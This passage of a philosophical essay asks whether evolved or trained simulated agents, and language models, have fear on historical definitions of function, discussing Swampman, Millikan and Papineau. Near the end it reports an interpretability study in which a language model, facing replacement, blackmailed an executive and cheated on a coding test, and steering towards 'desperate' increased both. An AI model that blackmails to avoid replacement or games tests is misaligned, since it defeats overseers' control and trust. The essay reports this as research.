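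| Selection requires reproduction, whoever writes the score | yes | no | no |
| Keeping some variants and discarding others is enough | yes | yes | no |
| A designer's purpose can also give a function | yes | doubtful | yes |
| A function is a present causal role | yes | yes | yes |

People who think computers only simulate selection treat all three alike, and so do causal-role theorists, for the opposite reason. Anyone whose view falls between these two has to explain why identical numbers differ in function.

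People who require reproduction exclude the sorting routine because its winner has no parents. Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) points out that talk of heritability and fitness presupposes knowing which individual is the parent of which. A random number generator produced the thousand sets of weights, and the routine only decided which one to keep, as in the Boxes experiment. If the routine copied its best sets with small changes and sorted again, as genetic programming does, this group would accept the result as selection. The group that rejects written scores still wouldn't, but it also has to deny that breeding greyhounds is selection.

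On Garson's account, differential retention can also produce functions, so the single sort has a better chance of producing one. Unlike rocks on a beach, the sets of weights compete for one place, so keeping one means discarding the others. The −10 is still there because prey that had it lived longer. But this history is rather thin, because it explains only why this set of weights survived. In the first laboratory, selection also explains why so many animals have the weight, since they inherited it from the ones it protected.

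The typed-in penalty has a purpose in the way a hammer does, because the programmer intended it to keep prey away from predators. This fits Larry Wright's broad definition of function, since the penalty is there because of what the programmer expected it to do. The sorting routine is a stranger case because its designer wanted long-lived prey and may never have thought about the predator weight. Anyone who accepts that either design or learning can give a state a function gives up premise B.

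Among the positions on which history matters, the easiest to defend seems to be the one that requires reproduction, regardless of who wrote the score. It counts breeding as selection, applies whatever the copies are made of, and gives a clear reason for excluding a single sort. Its weakness is that so much depends on whether the sorting routine makes copies, when the routine discards the weights that worked badly in either case.

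On this position, a weight that began without a function can acquire one. If the third laboratory released its prey into a world with births, deaths and mutation, predators would eat more of the mutants with a weaker penalty. After some hundreds of generations, the number might still be −10, but the prey would now have it because of what it did for their ancestors. Something like this happened in Avida. The researchers wrote the ancestor's copying instructions by hand. Thousands of generations later, when EQU first appeared in the population they examined most closely, three of the ancestor's instructions were still in the program because any program that lost one could not have reproduced. On the etiological account, those three instructions now have the function of copying the program.

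## Do evolved agents have emotions on the etiological definition?

If selection inside a computer is real selection, an evolved agent has an emotion on the etiological definition when its signal meets the five conditions. The table applies these conditions to seven kinds of system.

| System | Varies | Inherited | Unequal copying | Spread because of its effect | Does what an emotion does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
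| Exhaustive search | yes | no | no | no | slightly |
| Genetic programming | yes | yes | yes | probably | partly |
| Ackley and Littman's agents | yes | yes | yes | probably at first, less later | possibly |
| Simulated prey | yes | yes | yes | uncertain | partly |
| Scheutz's agents | yes | yes | yes | hunger probably, fear doubtful | fear partly, hunger less |
| Evolved neuromodulation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
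| Meta-gradient rewards | no | no | no | no | partly |

The exhaustive search fails every condition after the first because no candidate descended from another. Its best function for the world with food and water still included a penalty for thirst, which works like a bodily drive. The meta-gradient system fails the first four conditions because it had only one reward network at a time, but its penalty for approaching the harmful object B steers agents much as the prey's penalty does.

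In the other five systems, individuals differ in a weight, a network or a program, pass it on, and leave unequal numbers of copies. The rest of the entries need separate reasons:

- **Genetic programming.** The five signals probably explain the success of the best programs, and they resemble the judgments that produce emotions on appraisal theory.
- **Ackley and Littman's agents.** Shielding probably weakened selection on the evaluation network over time. A network that rates nearby carnivores as bad would teach avoidance.
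- **Simulated prey.** Fear evolved in most runs, but nobody has shown that it spread by saving prey from predators. The prey do learn to turn away from them.
- **Scheutz's agents.** The hunger weight evolved a consistent sign, while the weights behind fear and anger did not. Fear in these agents builds up and fades as emotions do, whereas hunger is a drive.
- **Evolved neuromodulation.** Selection kept the modulatory neurons for their effect on learning, but they don't make the agent seek or avoid anything.

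No row has a clear yes in every column. Hunger and neuromodulation have the best evidence of selection but are among the signals least like emotions. One reason may be that selection had more opportunity to favour hunger than fear, because an agent's energy matters at every step, while predators ate few of the prey in the earlier version of the prey simulation.

### Which part would be the emotion?

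At least four things in the prey could be its fear: the inherited weight, the learned prediction of future reward, the prediction error, or the whole response to a predator.

The weight is the part with the right history, but it stays the same throughout an animal's life, while fear starts and stops, so the weight is more like a timid temperament. The penalty it produces comes and goes, but it acts too slowly. Broekens, in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, points out that the biological function of a fear response is to influence action immediately, by making an animal flee or freeze. A newborn prey animal that meets its first predator receives the penalty but keeps moving as before until its next learning update.

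Broekens suggests that a learned prediction of future reward resembles fear when it is negative and hope when it is positive, because these emotions anticipate loss or gain. He also points to child development, where infants show distress in their first months but researchers usually first report fear at seven or eight months. A model of the worrying kind of fear should therefore depend on a signal that matters only after some learning. The prey's learned prediction meets this requirement, unlike the inherited weight, but newborn prey do not inherit the prediction.

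The prediction error is a worse candidate for fear. Suppose a prey animal keeps passing a spot where the sight of a predator brings a penalty of 1. Ignoring later rewards, its error is −1 on the first visit, when it expected nothing bad, and 0 once it has learned to expect the penalty. If the error were fear, an experienced animal would be calm beside a predator that frightened it the first time. Broekens instead connects this signal with joy and distress, and notes that people's joy at a joke also fades with repetition.

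Selection acted on the weight, but what resembles fear is the prediction and behaviour that each animal learns from it. The learned part may still qualify. A guitarist's callus is acquired, but people inherit skin that thickens under friction, probably because thickened skin protected their ancestors, and we would naturally say that the callus has the function of protecting the finger. The prey's learned avoidance could get its function in the same way, provided the weight spread because of the avoidance that animals learned from it. Learned avoidance is also loosely heritable, since the offspring of a fearful animal receive nearly the same weight and meet the same predators, so they tend to learn similar behaviour.

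That makes the whole response the best candidate, which also fits Cosmides and Tooby's claim that an emotion is "not reducible to any one category of effects". The problem hardly arises in SimWorld, because Scheutz's agents don't learn and the inherited weight directly produces the state that changes their behaviour.

### Can one number coordinate an animal?

Cosmides and Tooby list ten kinds of change in someone who fears that a predator is stalking them. Some are harder to imagine in a simple agent than shifts in hearing, hunger, memory and heart rate. The person may give an alarm cry or be unable to speak. They start to work out whether the predator has seen them and whether it has eaten recently. A real ambush can permanently change how they react to danger.

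The prey's response clearly includes one of the ten changes, a different choice of movement. Seeing a predator also triggers learning, but through the same algorithm that the prey uses for food. The prey's sensors don't become sharper, and it has no memories to search.

The reward function also has no way for fear to suppress hunger, because it only adds its terms together. For an animal with a food weight of 5, a meal is worth 5 whether the nearest predator is out of range or touching it. A trained network might still learn to ignore food when a predator is close. Kanagawa and Doya measured how prey turn and group, but did not test this. A simple test would be to record how strongly the same animal steers towards food with and without a predator in view.

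Cosmides and Tooby tie emotions to conflicts between an animal's other programs, which gives a reason to expect so little coordination here. Each prey animal has one small network, two motors and fixed sensors, so it has almost no separate programs that could conflict. A better test of their theory would give the prey several adjustable mechanisms, such as sensors that use more energy when they see further and a learning rate that can change from moment to moment. If the prey then evolved a single inherited switch that changed all of these when a predator appeared, that switch would be much closer to what Cosmides and Tooby call fear.

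The philosopher Andrea Scarantino sets a different standard in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*. He imagines two men who face a tiger with the same beliefs and desires. One calmly finds the exit. The other sweats, forgets where the exit is and runs in a random direction. Scarantino argues that only the second acts out of fear, because his tendency to avoid the tiger has taken priority. It interrupts whatever else he was doing, persists, limits what he can remember, and prepares his body to act.

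The prey do poorly on persistence. Their network has no memory, and its inputs are the current readings of touch, distance, movement and energy. Once an animal turns its back on a predator beyond touching distance, it can no longer detect the predator. Scarantino's criticism of the philosopher Jesse Prinz applies here too. Prinz holds that fear includes a signal for less of the present state. Scarantino objects that a pill that calmed the fear would then serve as well as escape, whereas real fear aims at safety. Looking away is like taking the pill, because it ends the prey's penalty without escape. The learned tendency to move away could still count as fear on Scarantino's account, if it aims at distance from the predator.

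The evolved system that comes closest to meeting the definition is the population of simulated fish described by Giske and colleagues, which is not in the table. When a fish's fear outweighs its hunger, the fish changes what it perceives, pursues and decides, and perhaps how it classifies others, which is about four of the ten changes. The fear takes priority in Scarantino's sense, though the fish has no body to prepare. The difference between males and females suggests that selection also adjusted the fear. But the fish never learn, and learning is one of the four things that emotions are supposed to coordinate.

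### Why call it fear?

Broekens says the first challenge for research on emotion in learning agents is to justify calling a particular signal an emotion, and calling it fear instead of something else. His example is the appraisal of control, which a researcher could measure as the difference in value between the agent's present situation and the next, or as the difference between the best and worst values available in the next. Broekens considers these measures equally plausible, but they can give different results. If an agent moves between two squares that each have a value of 5, and its actions in the new square have values between −3 and 5, its control is 0 by the first measure and 8 by the second.

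Fear also has many definitions, and Moerland and colleagues list seven in a table of eight papers. Gadanho and Hallam define an agent's fear as pain, and Salichs and Malfaz define it by the worst value the agent has ever learned for an action. For Shi and colleagues it is a growing penalty, and for Yu and colleagues it arises when an agent betrays others who cooperate. The prey are afraid whenever a predator comes closer by Shi and colleagues' definition, but never by Gadanho and Hallam's, because the prey's reward function has no term for damage.

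Broekens proposes settling such questions with shared tests that predict how a signal should behave if it is the emotion it is named after. One test is fear extinction, the gradual loss of a learned fear when the expected harm stops coming. The prey would probably fail because their penalty depends on seeing predators, not on being injured. They would still receive it if the predators lost their mouths, and their aversion could weaken only over generations. A trained household robot would do better, since its aversion to the stairs would fade if it kept trying them and no longer fell. But the test was designed for learned fears, and inborn fears in animals may also be hard to lose.

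Researchers can also name a signal only after seeing what it does. Moerland and colleagues describe a robot that Williams and colleagues trained with two internal nodes. One responded to progress and control and sped the robot up, while the other responded to pain and novelty and slowed it down. The researchers named the nodes "happy" and "fear" after seeing these effects. This avoids deciding in advance which emotion a signal represents, but the names still depend on people's judgment. Moerland and colleagues also found that no group had repeated another group's test scenario, so each could easily use its own standard.

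Some researchers think the label doesn't matter. Sznycer et al. call arguments about which systems count as emotions pointless, and would rather study how each system solves the problem it evolved to solve. Emotion Researcher's *A Science of Emotion without Feelings* raises the possibility of reducing emotions to other variables in a computational model and dropping the term. Kanagawa and Doya's results would be just as interesting if they replaced "fear" with "negative predator weight". But someone who argues that trained systems have no emotions can't avoid the question this way, because that conclusion is about what counts as an emotion.

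### No common ancestor

A definition based on shared ancestry could also exclude the prey. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, Griffiths looks for categories that let scientists generalize from a few cases to the rest. Biologists distinguish *homologies*, traits that descend from the same ancestral form, from *analogies*, traits that resemble one another because selection adapted unrelated structures to the same role. Bat and bird wings, for example, have similar aerodynamics but very different internal structures.

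Griffiths treats basic emotions, such as the sudden anger of someone who gets poked in the back, as homologies. Neuroscientists can learn about human fear from rats because humans and rats inherited the mechanism from a common ancestor. Rat fear and octopus fear are only analogous. Both are responses to danger, but the more closely one examines their mechanisms, the more likely they are to differ.

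The prey share no ancestor with any animal, so on this view their fear is at best analogous to ours, even if it meets all five conditions. Conversely, a trait can lose its selected function and still meet the descent requirement. The evaluation weights of Ackley and Littman's agents may have lost their function when they drifted, but they would remain the same trait because they descended from weights that had it.

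In a simulation, however, similarity need not come from ancestry. Prey from different runs have no common ancestor, so their fear is only analogous by Griffiths's standard. But their weights work identically because the researchers ran the same code each time, so his warning that analogies are shallow doesn't apply to them. The warning may also apply less strongly to the analogy between prey and rats, since the prey learn by a method related to theories of how animals learn. If those theories are right, the similarity goes deeper than one would expect from selection alone.

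Griffiths's argument also depends on what a category is used for. He notes that the category of pets is useless for studying anatomy but might be useful in social psychology. A broad category of responses to danger might similarly help ecologists, who could ask whether fear is stronger where predators hunt better, as it was in the prey simulation. Griffiths also doubts that "emotion" refers to a single kind of thing. He compares it with "jade", a word that covers two different minerals. If he is right, asking whether the simulated prey have emotions may be like asking whether a new green stone is jade when it is neither mineral but serves the same purpose.

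### Does this make emotion too cheap?

Each prey animal's network has 64 hidden units. If that is enough for fear, fear requires very little, and Scheutz's agents in SimWorld would need only 12 units. A bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical also has a mechanism that selection favoured because it kept bacteria away from harm. If a mechanism needs only that function to count as fear, the bacterium is afraid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on emotion, a definition of emotion should aim to be compatible with ordinary usage and theoretically fruitful. A definition that attributes fear to bacteria fits ordinary usage poorly.

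A defender of the etiological definition can accept this result. Biologists call a fruit fly's heart a heart because it pumps, even though it is little more than a tube. Sznycer et al. expect each emotion's design to reflect the problem it was selected to solve, and they reject a uniform architecture for all emotions. An animal with a simple problem might therefore have a simple fear. This position is consistent, but it makes the word "fear" much less informative. Knowing that a creature can be afraid would let us infer something about its past and its behaviour, but almost nothing about whether the rest of its mind resembles ours.

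Another option is to require more complexity. Moerland and colleagues endorse the advice of Lola Cañamero, an early researcher in the field, not to give an agent more emotion than its interactions with its environment require. A minimum number of units would be arbitrary, but Cosmides and Tooby's account offers a better reason for a limit. If an emotion's job is to coordinate an animal's programs, an agent with nothing to coordinate can't have a state that does this job. This requirement already follows from the fifth condition, so it doesn't need adding to the definition. It excludes the bacterium and probably the prey, but the fish are a harder case.

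On Scarantino's account, the boundary between emotions and other states is gradual. Priority comes in degrees, from terror of a charging tiger to nerves before a talk, and he accepts that some states will be borderline cases. He also counts a reflex as emotional only if there are impulsive emotional actions with the same goal, so a creature with only reflexes would have no emotions, even if those reflexes protected it well.

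The definition may also seem too generous because people hear "afraid" as a claim about feeling. Adolphs (2016), in *How should neuroscience study emotions?*, separates the emotional state from the conscious experience of it and from the attribution of emotions to others. Adolphs and Andler, in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*, start with what emotions do and set experience aside, which lets researchers study emotions in animals. On this approach, researchers could attribute a fear state to a small network without claiming that it feels fear.

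According to The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum*, some researchers reserve "emotion" for cases where conscious experience is evident, and say instead that animals have "affective states". One reason they give is that the brain circuits that make an animal freeze may differ from those behind the conscious experience of fear, so calling them "fear circuits" could lead researchers to develop treatments for the wrong target. Calling a reward weight "fear" could similarly lead readers to conclude that the prey suffer, which the simulation gives no evidence for. Kanagawa and Doya's term "fear-like" avoids this.

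## What evolved agents show about the history requirement

Whether or not the simulated prey have fear, researchers could use them to build two agents that differ only in their past. Suppose prey in one laboratory evolve a weight of −10 for seeing a predator, and this weight spread because it kept their ancestors from getting caught. Another laboratory adjusts a single reward function by meta-gradient until its four weights, rounded to whole numbers, match the evolved ones. Each laboratory then raises one newborn. If the newborns have the same starting network, live in copies of the same world and use the same sequence of random numbers, they will be identical at every step of their lives.

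Suppose also that the prey's response to predators does enough of what fear does to meet the fifth condition. The twin argument against the etiological definition then goes like this:

1. The evolved animal and the trained animal have the same weights and would behave identically in any situation.
2. On the etiological definition, the evolved animal's response to predators is fear and the trained animal's is not.
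3. If the definition is right, whether an animal is afraid can therefore depend on a difference in its past that has left no trace in the animal.
4. Whether an animal is afraid can't depend on such a difference.
5. So the definition is wrong.

Engineers can make premise 1 true. Premise 2 follows from the definition and the two suppositions, and premise 3 follows from 1 and 2. A defender of the definition therefore has to reject premise 4 and accept that history matters even though nothing differs in the present.

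This is not absurd in itself, since even a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery if it didn't come from the right press. But people use fear to explain what an animal does, and nobody uses a banknote's origin to explain how the paper folds. "It turned because it was afraid" seems to explain the trained animal's turn as well as the evolved animal's. Premise 4 is most plausible if the main use of the word "fear" is to explain behaviour.

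### Swampman and his buildable cousins

The twin argument is a version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson. In his 1987 story, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless denied that Swampman had any thoughts. It couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, for example, because it had never met them.

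Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains mental states by their evolved functions, had described a similar accidental double in 1984. She wrote that it would have "no fears, and no hopes" because its evolutionary history would be wrong. In *On Swampkinds*, first published in 1996, she explains that Davidson was concerned with the replica's missing personal past, while she was more concerned with its missing ancestors. The trained prey animal lacks only the ancestors, since it learns to avoid predators during its own life.

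Chance can produce a twin of an evolved simulated agent without the thermodynamic miracle that Swampman requires. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, sets him aside because of that miracle, and Millikan ends her paper with the half-serious suggestion that he is impossible. If a simulated agent has four reward weights, each a whole number from −10 to 10, there are 21⁴, or 194,481, possible sets of weights. A program that draws a million sets at random will produce the evolved set about five times.

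Researchers can also vary a twin's history as they like, and some of the results are awkward for the etiological definition. If someone copies the evolved weights into a new file, the copy has the same ancestors as the original and so the same function. The same seems to be true if a programmer reads −10 in a published table and types it in, since the number is still there because of the animals it protected. If she had thought of −10 herself, it would have no such function, even though the two programs would be identical.

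Mutation produces another awkward case for the etiological definition. Suppose a parent has a predator weight of 0 and its child, after an unusually large mutation, has −10. Selection has not yet favoured this weight, so by that definition the child isn't afraid, however well it avoids predators. The child's own offspring inherit −10 partly because it kept their parent alive, so they begin to count as afraid. Defenders of the definition can't dismiss this case as imaginary, because every selected trait has a first bearer, in nature as well as in computers. They can say that a function becomes established gradually, but then each generation is more clearly afraid than the last while behaving in the same way.

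### How defenders reply

The most direct reply is that a thing's function explains why it is there, and the twin animals differ in why their states exist. A word that refers to why a state exists should therefore apply to them differently.

One could object that the dispute is only about words. Millikan recalls an argument William James described, about a man who circles a tree while a squirrel keeps the trunk between them. Whether the man has "gone around" the squirrel depends on what "going around" means. "Fear" might likewise have a present sense and a historical sense. Both would apply to animals, and one would apply without the other only in twins.

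Millikan answers that sciences need *real kinds*, which are groups whose members resemble one another for a good reason, so that studying a few teaches us about the rest. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit their genes from earlier frogs and selection removes most harmful changes. Swampman resembles other people only because he happens to resemble Davidson. He belongs to no biological group, so nothing determines whether his brain is working properly. Millikan says that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking. She also reports Karen Neander's argument that biologists' definition of a species excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens* and that philosophers should not change it. Millikan agrees about the definition but thinks one still has to show why it matters.

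The appeal to real kinds works better against Swampman than against the trained prey animal. Another laboratory that ran the same training in the same world would probably get a similar weight, and the similarity would not be a coincidence. Millikan counts a car model, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, as a rough real kind. So trained agents can form real kinds too, and the remaining question is whether evolved and trained avoidance belong to one kind or two. Selection and training both strengthened the penalty because approaching predators led to losses, which is some reason to count them as one kind.

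David Papineau, another defender of selected functions, gives a different reply in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*. He compares the theory that beliefs are selected states with the discovery that water is H₂O. People pick out water by its role, as the colourless, tasteless liquid they can drink, and chemists found out what fills that role in the actual world. Imagining a world where some other liquid fills it doesn't show that the chemists were wrong. In the same way, imagining Swampman doesn't show that actual beliefs lack a history of selection.

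Someone could defend the etiological definition of emotion along the same lines, but Papineau accepts that actual counterexamples would be "a real threat". Scientists might dismiss a few for the sake of a simple and unified theory, but many counterexamples would show that the theory was false.

Simulated twins can actually exist, but they are weak counterexamples to the definition, because few people would say that a penalty for seeing predators fills the everyday role of fear. Swampman would fill the role completely but doesn't exist. Real trained systems that filled much more of the role than the prey do would be stronger counterexamples.

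### How critics reply

Richmond (2025), in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, accepts that Swampman is not an example of a real kind, but still finds him useful. Neuroscientists sometimes study an animal that has lost part of its brain. If it performs a task equally well and in the same way, the missing part probably wasn't contributing. Richmond uses Swampman to test the contribution of history in the same way. He imagines sending Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either which one it has. He finds no way in which the scientists studying Swampman would do worse at explaining how their subject remembers things or finds his way around. He concludes that explanations of this kind don't rely on history.

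Richmond's test concerns how mental states represent things, but it is easy to repeat with the prey. Two laboratories could record when each twin turns, set its predator weight to zero, or move it to a world with no predators, and they would get identical results. Their answers would differ only on where the weight came from and what the animal's relatives are likely to be like. Richmond sets aside the question of origin, since he agrees that history explains how an organism got its abilities.

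A defender can reply that history helps in practice. Papineau compares it to learning that an odd spinning wheel was once a bicycle, which would explain its quirks to someone who didn't know exactly how it worked. He concedes that someone who already knew all its causal powers would learn nothing more about them. This concession greatly weakens the reply in the case of the prey, because researchers can read the entire program. Knowing an animal's history would help much more if the animal were controlled by a large network that nobody fully understands.

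On a middle view, learning can also supply the history. If feedback can give a state a function, as Dretske and Shea hold, the trained twin's penalty has a function and the twins no longer differ. Richmond notes that, for people who count learning and survival as selection, even Swampman acquires a history during his first morning. He answers that one can send Swampman to the laboratory earlier. Similarly, a researcher could stop the prey simulation before the first learning update. An animal with randomly drawn weights would then have no evolutionary or learning history, yet it would be identical to a newborn with evolved weights. The middle view therefore removes the conflict for most real systems but not for every possible twin.

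### The ranking problem

The history requirement also has a strange consequence for systems that are not twins. A forager in Scheutz's SimWorld has a network of 12 units and can do very little. Suppose it inherits a negative weight for other agents, which spread because it kept the forager's ancestors out of fatal collisions. On a lenient reading of the fifth condition, its response to a near miss would then be fear. A large language model, a program trained to continue text, would have no emotions on the same definition because it is a trained-only system, even though it can discuss fear, recognise it in others and, according to recent experiments, change its behaviour under the influence of something like it.

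These experiments examine a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes each *token* (a word or part of a word). Researchers look for a direction in these numbers, called an *emotion vector*, that corresponds to an emotion. In *steering*, they add this vector to the activations, or subtract it, and see whether the model's output changes.

The second step is essential. As *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, being able to read an emotion from the activations doesn't show that changing them will change what the model writes. In several studies it did:

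- *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that emotions had consistent directions across layers, datasets and languages. Steering shifted the emotion of rewritten text by roughly 50 per cent on average in Hindi, the weakest language.
- *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) covered nine models from five families. Steering changed behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters.
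- *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) steered models that interpret images. On average this changed the emotion they reported for 47 per cent of the pictures in one collection, but the gender they reported for only 2 per cent.

The most detailed study is Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which examined the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word itself. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors were also active in situations that named no emotion. When a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for more, the "terrified" vector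 was more active for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000.

The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into ratings, which ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for being trusted with something important. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

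Two other tests concerned misbehaviour. In one, the model played an assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In the other, it had to write a function that added up lists of numbers faster than legitimate code could, and it could cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test lists. The table shows how often the model misbehaved when the steering was 5 per cent of the typical size of the activations.

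| Behaviour | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Towards "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmailing the executive | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on the list task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so a simple scale from good to bad can't explain the results. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. When steered towards desperation on the list task, the model cheated without showing desperation in its writing.

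These effects are much richer than any in the forager, and the causal evidence is better than for the simulated prey, whose evolved weights nobody has yet switched off. But the language model still isn't clearly ahead when judged by its present organisation. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and they found no convincing sign of a lasting emotional state. Someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the model may have to look back at the earlier text and activate the emotion again. The same vectors are also used for the user, the assistant and characters in stories. Danger to a user can activate "terrified", so activity in that vector need not be a response to danger to the model itself.

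It is also unclear whether the model would have emotions under the middle view. Training on human text probably produced the vectors because a writer's mood helps to predict the next word. Their learned function would then be to represent fear in whoever is speaking, rather than to cope with danger. Sofroniew and colleagues presume that language models also learn representations of hunger. If so, a model can have a concept of hunger without ever running low on energy, while an evolved forager needs energy but has no concept of hunger.

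Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that later training could have adapted the vectors to guide the assistant's behaviour. They compared the model before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Its emotional responses were broadly similar, with a shift towards states like "brooding" and "reflective" and away from ones like "playful" and "spiteful". The shift was nearly the same for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts. The later training changed how active the vectors were, but the comparison doesn't show that it kept any of them because they helped the assistant deal with a threat or a loss.

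*How Emotions Affect LLMs*, from the Luo Lab at Stanford, calls it debatable whether a language model's emotional computations can teach us about those of biological brains. The forager has the opposite limitation, because its history is like an animal's but it has almost none of an animal's emotional mechanisms.

A defender of the etiological definition can accept the ranking. Biologists classify the lancelet, a small and nearly brainless sea creature, as a closer relative of humans than the octopus is, because they classify by descent, not sophistication. This defence is sound as long as people use the definition only to trace origins, and don't infer from it that the forager deserves more moral concern. Papineau came to a similar conclusion after a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople, since on his theory they had no beliefs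 or plans. Papineau agreed that it would be wrong, and argued that moral concern depends on the role a state plays, whatever fills that role.

### What simulations can test

Simulations can show whether selection reliably produces emotion-like signals, but this takes more than five runs per setting. If a predator weight were equally likely to evolve as positive or negative by chance, it would be negative in at least 15 of 20 independent runs only about 2 per cent of the time. The prey could also inherit a dummy weight, attached to a sensor that always reads zero. This weight would mutate and spread with the others but never affect behaviour, so it would show how far a weight can change through drift or through being inherited alongside useful weights.

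Comparing two agents with the same organisation but different histories can't show whether history is part of what an emotion is. Someone who requires the right history and someone who requires only the right organisation would expect the same measurements from both agents, but disagree about whether to call the signals in both of them emotions. Finding that selection always produces fear-like signals wouldn't settle the question either, since it would show that evolution reliably produces them but leave open whether anything else could.

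Simulations could still test Millikan's reason for caring about history. Researchers could evolve 20 reward functions and train another 20 in the same world, choose those with a similar penalty for seeing predators, and move their agents to worlds new to both groups. If a reward function's origin helped predict how its agents coped, beyond what the size of the penalty predicted, that would support treating evolved and trained fear as separate kinds. If it didn't, the case for a single kind would be stronger. Evolved fear alone may vary a good deal, as it did among the simulated fish of Giske and colleagues.
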